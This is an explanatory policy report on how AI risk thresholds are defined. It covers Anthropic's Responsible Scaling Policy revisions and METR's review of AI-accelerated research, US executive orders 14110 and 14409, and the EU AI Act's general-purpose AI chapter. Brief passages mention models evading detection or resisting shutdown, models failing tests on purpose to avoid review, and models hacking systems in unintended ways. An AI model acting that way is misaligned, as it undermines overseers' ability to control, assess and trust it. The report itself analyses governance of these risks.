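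Anthropic has also rewritten the higher of its two weapons thresholds. In February 2026, the threshold covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that can substitute for expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The test is whether a model could do work for which a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold therefore covers smaller disasters but requires a more capable model. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

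OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have had a cyber category since their first versions. Anthropic's July 2026 table has four thresholds: two for weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research. None covers cyber attacks. Anthropic can still assess cyber risks in its periodic Risk Reports, which must cover at least these four thresholds. But a model that made destructive cyber attacks much easier would not cross any of the policy's thresholds for that reason alone.

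The treatment of loss of control has changed more than that of any other category. Anthropic first used a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it made this only a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the levels it originally chose did not justify the stronger safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite introduced "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and by July Anthropic had renamed these "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing the definition.

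That threshold depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and evade detection. The same model could therefore be in scope at a company where it writes most of the code but not at one where it only answers customers' questions.

OpenAI replaced "model autonomy" with the narrower "AI self-improvement" and made autonomous replication a research category. Google DeepMind began with autonomy, added an approach to deceptive models in February 2025, and extended it that September to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. Researchers are still working out which abilities would warn of a loss of control, which probably explains much of the change in these categories.

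### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because AI that improves AI could outpace the company's ability to assess new dangers. It has changed the threshold's wording several times since.

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research; a separate, higher threshold covers dramatic acceleration |
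| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI help |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much |

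On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the threshold with the one about compressing two years of AI progress into one.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either of two things: AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve, or AI doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the first. A footnote gives an example in which, in a normal year, training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient:

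normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

Researchers' labour must increase by even more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that algorithmic progress depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model, labour must then grow by the square of the speed-up, so a threefold speed-up takes about nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic would have reached the threshold at a far smaller speed-up if "double" had referred to productivity.

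The July revision made the threshold harder to reach in another way, by comparing progress with the earlier pace instead of the pace expected without AI tools. Suppose progress would have slowed to 60% of its former pace without the tools, and the tools raise it to 120%. This counts as a doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that in a case like this the trend might continue without accelerating. The change fits that purpose, but AI could be doing much of the company's research without the threshold applying.

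### METR's assessment and the word "expect"

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that risk from automated research was low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other faults. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

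In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, while still considering it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

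On 5 November, METR published its own findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with internal performance data, staffing and compute figures, surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

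The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, went further and concluded from the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed it. The main weakness in her reading is that the threshold refers to aggregate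 capabilities, whereas much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

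By its own account, Anthropic would not have met the threshold without the words "or expect". The words also let it act without first settling whether progress had already doubled. Including a forecast makes sense because some precautions have to come before the danger, which is also the reason for the "could" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But the policy does not specify how soon the expected doubling must arrive, so, read literally, a doubling that Anthropic expected in five years would count today. Outsiders can roughly compare an observed rate with public benchmarks, but the company's forecast rests on unreleased models and private data.

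It is also unclear what the determination requires. The policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes crosses the research threshold. Anthropic's finding of 10 November concerned future models and the overall pace of research, so on a literal reading no current model was classified as highly capable and the review requirement did not yet apply.

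Crossing the threshold also does not automatically stop development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. That changed with the February 2026 rewrite, which separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It could seldom show that, because several companies have models of similar capability.

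### When a law makes the company's words binding

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The company still chooses its capability thresholds and its response to them, but it can break the law by ignoring the ones it has published. A regulator could then have to decide what the company meant by "expect" or "significantly help".

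The duty is only as strong as the company's wording. A promise that "we will delay deployment" can be enforced much more readily than one that "we aim to" do so. Anthropic openly describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", which makes them difficult to violate.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic's research threshold therefore has force under SB 53 only as far as its compliance framework adopts it. When OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Keeping the documents separate lets a company promise more in its voluntary policy than it could safely promise in a document that a regulator enforces, but the more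 ambitious promises may have no legal force.

Regulation can also restore a category that a company has dropped. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess risks including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework.

Anthropic's threshold also gained legal significance when the company described it in a securities filing, because US law makes companies liable to investors for material misstatements in such filings. That liability concerns whether the description was accurate and does not oblige Anthropic to adopt any particular safeguard. SB 53 comes closer to imposing such an obligation, but a developer can still change an inconvenient threshold before reaching it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification.

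## Two US executive orders: a public compute figure in 2023, a classified test in 2026

Under a company's safety framework, the company decides which of its models need extra precautions. Two US presidents have used executive orders to have the federal government decide instead. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set a compute figure that any developer could compare with its own training run. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities.

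An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that it can impose new duties on companies only by using powers Congress has already granted. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Trump's order asks companies to cooperate voluntarily.

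### The "dual-use foundation model"

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Order 14110 combined it with Stanford's term "foundation model" and set five conditions, all of which a model had to meet to qualify.

| Condition | Effect on scope |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | Leaves out models trained on one kind of data, such as protein sequences |
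| "Generally uses self-supervision" (learns by predicting parts of its own data, without human labels) | Fits nearly all large language models, and "generally" allows exceptions |
| Has at least "tens of billions of parameters" | Leaves out small models, however capable |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Leaves out single-purpose models |
| Performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or "could be easily modified" to do so | Leaves out harmless models, but brings in those that a little extra training would make dangerous |

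The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. Because the order introduced these examples with "such as", other serious dangers could count too.

The definition's final sentence kept a model in scope even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. So a company could not take a model out of scope by training it to refuse questions about nerve agents. This made sense for a security rule, because users find ways around refusals and anyone who steals a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

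The parameter condition is the weakest part of the definition, because "tens of billions" is inexact and a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. The danger condition fits the order's purpose much better, but a developer would have had to guess how easily somebody could modify its model. The order therefore needed a simpler test for who had to report.

### The interim trigger and where it came from

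Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to set, and regularly update, the technical conditions that would make a model reportable. Until the secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. If the order had counted only floating-point operations, a developer might have stayed under the threshold by doing part of the training in integer arithmetic.

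The reporting trigger and the definition covered different sets of models. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations could meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model if it was dangerous enough, but it would be far below the reporting threshold, while a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be above it. The biological trigger differed even more from the definition because it covered specialised models that fail the "broad data" condition. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

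The two thresholds also affected different kinds of developer. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed takes about 530 weeks to perform 10^23 operations, so a laboratory with 50 chips could reach the biological threshold in under eleven weeks. The general threshold, 10^26, is a thousand times higher. A university might therefore have had to report a protein model, but it could not have afforded to train a language model above the general threshold. The lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left a gap because a general model could train on a great deal of DNA data and still be subject only to the higher threshold.

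The order did not explain either number. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* had used 10^26 as an example three months earlier. In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had played a key role in drafting the order and had championed its reporting requirements. Its sources were a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Neither fact establishes who chose 10^26. The drafters may have taken it from the white paper, or the order and the paper may both have drawn on the same discussions among a small circle of specialists.

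The drafters evidently set the general threshold to get reports on the next generation of models without burdening the developers of existing ones. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. The reasoning behind the 10^23 threshold for biological models is less clear. These models generally need less compute than language models, which justifies a lower threshold, but the government did not publish how it arrived at one a thousand times lower.

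### What companies had to report, and the revocation

A company developing a reportable model, or planning to, had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response

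Until the government issued guidance on testing, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. It did not have to pass the tests, and the government gained no power to block a release.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. The interim line was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. At full speed such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

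10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

The cluster rule thus told the government who was able to train a reportable model within weeks, whether or not they had started.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports and keep the temporary figure of 10^26. The department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office. He had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which he said held back innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he revoked it by Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A further order that month, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, revoked other AI policies as barriers to innovation.

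The federal trigger lasted less than fifteen months. The number lasted longer, because legislators in California and elsewhere had already copied it.

### The "covered frontier model"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Within two months, the administration that had repealed Biden's order issued its own. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, uses the term "covered frontier model" but does not define it. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered.

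The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are covered. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order does not mention compute, parameters or breadth. Read literally, the order would let the director cover a small, specialised hacking model that nobody would call frontier, and leave out the world's best general model if it was poor at hacking.

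The order also asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Shortening it reduced both the possible delay for companies and the time for testing, but did not change which models were covered. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Theo Bearman argues that agencies should use the full 30 days, noting that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies allowed them.

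Section 3, which contains these provisions, ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy, and businesses that had built on the models learned without warning that the government could cut off a critical supplier.

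On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes the company's explanation: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

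Neither episode depended on the definition of a covered frontier model, because the classified process was not due until 1 August. The government named two of Anthropic's models and made a request about one of OpenAI's. The order's disclaimer limits what section 3 authorises and does not affect any powers the government has under export law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, therefore overstates the legal point when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer would have drawn much the same lesson from the shutdown whether or not the controls contradicted the disclaimer.

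### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed this but given no details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others went to the White House the next day, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The public and much of the industry were not told which models the framework covers, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

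One part of its scope is public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. The text expressly says that it does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once developers have released them. It therefore does nothing about Kimi K3 or Qwen, two leading Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said a framework for cooperation before release "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

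The exception makes sense for a voluntary scheme, since Chinese companies have little reason to seek favour in Washington and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. It suits a test of cyber capability less well. If an open model and a closed one are equally good at finding software flaws, the open one is harder to control, because its developer cannot cut off an attacker's access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a White House adviser under Biden, told Axios that the exception could help Chinese open-source companies, which was probably not what the administration wanted.

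### Secrecy and the charge of licensing

De Mooy's main objection is that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. A developer can ask the government only if it joins the scheme. The Congressional Research Service notes that participation may bring closer security cooperation but also probing questions about a model's design and training data. Without a published threshold, a small company can't judge whether asking is worth the trouble.

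Supporters of the classified test cite national security. Rosen, the institute's director of frontier security research, sees classified benchmarks and a process for identifying covered models as important steps towards managing the risks more systematically. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published set of hacking problems could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about, and developers could train their models to pass it, or to fail it if failing meant avoiding review.

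De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she argues that the government has long published thresholds while keeping its methods secret. Encryption export rules, for example, gave key lengths in bits, so companies could work out their obligations without knowing how the government assessed a product. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, with classified tests for the models it selects.

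This is the stronger argument, and it is compatible with the order, which requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. The order does not require secrecy about the length of a review, the grounds for extending it, the criteria for choosing trusted partners or how a developer can appeal, and publishing these would not help anyone cheat on a test. A public screen based on compute would still have the usual weaknesses of compute thresholds, as De Mooy acknowledges.

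It is less clear whether the scheme amounts to licensing, in which the law forbids a release until the government approves it. No law forbade OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 openly in June, and the Congressional Research Service says the order stops short of licensing. The Center for American Progress replies that OpenAI hardly agreed freely, since it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. It also warns that a president could use secret approvals to favour friends, for instance by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

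The critics have good evidence for June and July, when OpenAI delayed a launch because the government asked and released the model broadly after the government agreed. The charge is harder to test for the period since August because the rules are secret. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects to power exercised without public rules or court review, and that objection holds even if every decision so far was sensible.

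Some of the order's supporters worry that it covers too little. Bearman wants the NSA to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI that speeds up AI research, when it decides which models the order covers. O'Brien wants the order to include models that companies build only for internal use. The order's access period runs up to the date a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company could avoid review. De Mooy adds that some dangers arise from several AI agents working together, and testing one model at a time may miss them.

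### "Super intelligence" and the September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434 and an industry accord. The order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but neither document defines a new class of models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, traces the choice to a speech at the United Nations in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

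Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The order defines the term using the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes terminology but not the scope of existing federal law. The firm warns that complications could arise if federal wording diverges from that of state laws, technical standards and companies' compliance programmes.

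The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence to Congress, along with possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. A narrower definition of AI could reduce the reach of laws that rely on the current one, but only if Congress adopted it.

The accord commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to "four layers of controls and audits" for frontier models. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them, these are:

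- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces the accord nearly in full. The reproduced text does not define a frontier model, give a compute figure, compare models with existing ones or mention the NSA's test. The companies that signed are known, but each can decide which of its models the promises cover. The coverage is least clear for Nvidia, because it mainly makes chips but also develops models.

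The accord covers a broader range of harms than Order 14409. It lists biosecurity and chemical threats alongside cybersecurity, and includes a request that companies prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed such incidents.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense, and bills now before Congress would write government approval of models into law. Any such law would have to supply the missing definition.

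### The same models under each order

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Result on a test of cyber capability |
| Harm named | Serious risks to security, the economy, health or safety, including weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control | Advanced cyber capability only |
| Publicity | Definition and figures public, company reports confidential | Test classified, framework unpublished |
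| Who decides | Commerce Secretary sets the conditions, and developers compare their own figures | NSA director decides for each model |
| What follows | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before wider sharing |

Three hypothetical models show how much the two scopes differ. The first takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train and is excellent at breaking into computer networks. It falls below the 2023 reporting threshold but is the kind of model the 2026 order is meant to cover. The second takes 2 × 10^26 operations, is mediocre at hacking and could help a novice make a biological weapon. It would be reportable under the 2023 order but would probably fall outside the 2026 test. The third is a protein model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations, which would be reportable under the 2023 order but irrelevant to a test of hacking.

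The 2026 trigger therefore detects one danger better but cannot detect the others. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift between the two orders, from AI safety (such as making models act in line with human values) to security against threats such as cyber attacks.

The orders also differ in how their scope can change. The Commerce Department published its proposed reporting rule for public comment, so companies could see a new threshold coming and argue against it. The NSA can change its threshold without telling anyone outside the process, which makes it easier to keep up with better models. But a developer whose last model was not covered learns little about whether its next one will be, and Congress cannot easily tell whether the NSA changed the threshold because the danger changed or because a company complained.

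## "General-purpose AI" in the EU AI Act: from exclusion to a chapter of its own

A single administration issued both US orders, but the European Union's AI Act is a statute, and three institutions had to agree on its wording: the Commission, which proposes EU laws; the Council, which represents the member states' governments; and the elected Parliament. The term "general-purpose AI" entered the drafts in November 2021 as a category the law would exclude. When the EU published the Act in July 2024, the term was in the title of a chapter imposing duties.

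### A law organised by purpose

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI. Aspen Digital describes the proposal as a framework organised around a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider supplies it for. A program for ranking job applicants, for example, was high-risk because its provider supplied it for that use.

GPT-3 did not fit this scheme, because OpenAI sold access to it without specifying a use. The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of Council meetings quoted in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

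Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, wrote this reasoning into its November 2021 draft of the law. The draft added an Article 52a on systems able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. The accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, stated that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The Act's duties depended on an intended purpose, so offering such a system did not by itself trigger any of them.

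Article 52a placed the duties on whoever gave a general-purpose system a specific intended purpose. If a small recruitment firm had built a tool for ranking CVs on top of GPT-3, the firm would have become the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to document it, test it and take responsibility for its training data. OpenAI would have had no duties, not even to give the firm the information it needed to comply.

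### France reverses the rule

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and that May deleted Article 52a, which Slovenia had used to exclude general-purpose systems from the law because they had no particular purpose. The replacement, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), described these systems in almost the same way but brought them under the law because they could serve many purposes. Under a new Article 4b, references to a system's intended purpose would mean its "possible use" as a high-risk system or as a component of one.

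The developer would have had to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have had to help companies that built high-risk products on its system. France left out the high-risk rules on record-keeping and human oversight, which depend more on where people use a system. The developer would have been allowed to assess its own compliance.

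Article 4b had two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue, were exempt however powerful their systems were. Other developers were exempt if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses, as long as they did this in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore have been enough, unless a regulator could show that the developer had acted in bad faith or had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

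Agence Europe reported that the member states discussed the text on 17 May. According to the minutes Schyns quotes, some governments welcomed it, while others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation".

The definition could also cover a program that did nothing but transcribe speech, because the test was whether a function was generally applicable, not how many functions a system had. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, objected that the draft definitions made it hard to tell general-purpose systems from others. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* reports that Alexandra Belias of DeepMind recommended adding criteria such as the range of tasks a model can perform, while Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture preferred a term that researchers already used, such as "foundation models".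 Parliament's drafters adopted both suggestions in 2023.

The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It kept general-purpose systems in scope but postponed the duties. Futurium's *Council of EU* explains that some of the high-risk requirements would apply only after the Commission had specified how in an "implementing act", a detailed rule adopted later. The Commission first had to consult and assess the impact, which Schyns expected to take at least a year and a half.

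### Lobbying to restore the exclusion

Most of Schyns' evidence about general-purpose AI dates from after the French text. Google complained to the Commission that France's proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers", and argued in a July 2022 paper that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, that the Act didn't need a specific section on these systems. In September BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft founded, urged the EU to reject the proposals. The US government warned the Czechs in an unofficial paper that risk-management duties for every provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems contradicted the law's risk-based approach.

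These documents show that companies defended the exclusion, but not that they wrote it. The Commission's own view that only uses needed regulating is enough to explain Article 52a. But Council diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, so a lack of records from 2021 proves little. Schyns acknowledges that this secrecy makes influence hard to trace, though she thinks the lobbying had the desired effect on the Council's final position. Her employer campaigns against corporate lobbying, which is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, but not about the letters and minutes she quotes.

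Microsoft mainly argued that nobody can meet high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool is for. The argument has some merit, because testing a CV-ranking tool for accuracy is quite different from testing a medical one. But the company that knows the purpose usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, made this point to TIME when she and other experts signed a letter in favor of including general-purpose AI. She said developers settle how a model will work while they are building and calibrating it.

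Small companies also had reason to want the Act to cover the developers of general-purpose AI. BSA warned that regulation would hurt small developers, but Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that his organisation had advised its members not to sign BSA's letter because it saw no benefit for them. Under the exclusion, small companies would have had to pay for the compliance of models they did not build.

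### Parliament turns to the model

Schyns records that in Parliament, the Greens and the Left initially wanted to treat any system as high-risk if its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate", while the conservative ECR group proposed Slovenia's exclusion again, nearly word for word. In March 2023 the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed a high-risk label for systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, replied that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Members registered 67 lobbying meetings about AI that month, more than in any other month covered by the Observatory's 2023 data.

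By April, Parliament's drafters had set out a different plan in *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*. It defined a "foundational model" as an AI system "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This largely followed Stanford's definition of a "foundation model", the spelling Parliament used in the text it adopted in June. A recital excluded "simple multi-purpose AI systems" and components not adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which ruled out the speech transcriber.

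A new Article 28b gave developers duties that applied regardless of a model's intended or possible uses. In the April draft, developers had to work with independent experts to find and reduce the dangers they could foresee for people's health, safety and fundamental rights, for the environment, and for democracy and the rule of law. They also had to vet their datasets and register the model in an EU database. The draft would also have made them collect a copy of each business customer's identity document. Article 28b covered open-source models and contained neither of the French exceptions.

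The draft also defined "large training runs" as those that needed computing resources "above a very high threshold", and left the EU's planned AI Office to set that threshold. So the EU's drafts covered training compute three months before *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, but they only had officials monitor it and did not use it to trigger duties.

Corporate Europe Observatory says lobbying led to the retreat from a high-risk label for all general-purpose systems. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil-society network, also found Parliament's position "much less broad" than its earlier work. The timing is consistent with lobbying, but also with Voss's simpler explanation that the earlier proposal covered too much harmless activity. Companies still objected after the change. Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, then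 withdrew the threat, and 150 European companies signed a letter against heavy regulation of foundation models.

### The Council's adjective and Parliament's noun

When the institutions met to settle the text, the Council's draft regulated general-purpose AI systems and Parliament's regulated foundation models. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, notes that the different definitions made it hard to measure how far apart the two sides were. A presidency note of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), proposed the combined term "general-purpose AI model", which applied the Council's adjective to the models Parliament wanted to regulate. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a dispute over a stricter tier for the strongest models. According to the law firm CMS, the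 term "foundation models" does not appear in the final Act.

Commission officials explained the choice of words at a press briefing the following Monday. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, they "were looking for a more general term" because they thought later models might use different techniques. Another account of the briefing, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, applies the same reasoning to "frontier", though that part is the reporter's paraphrase.

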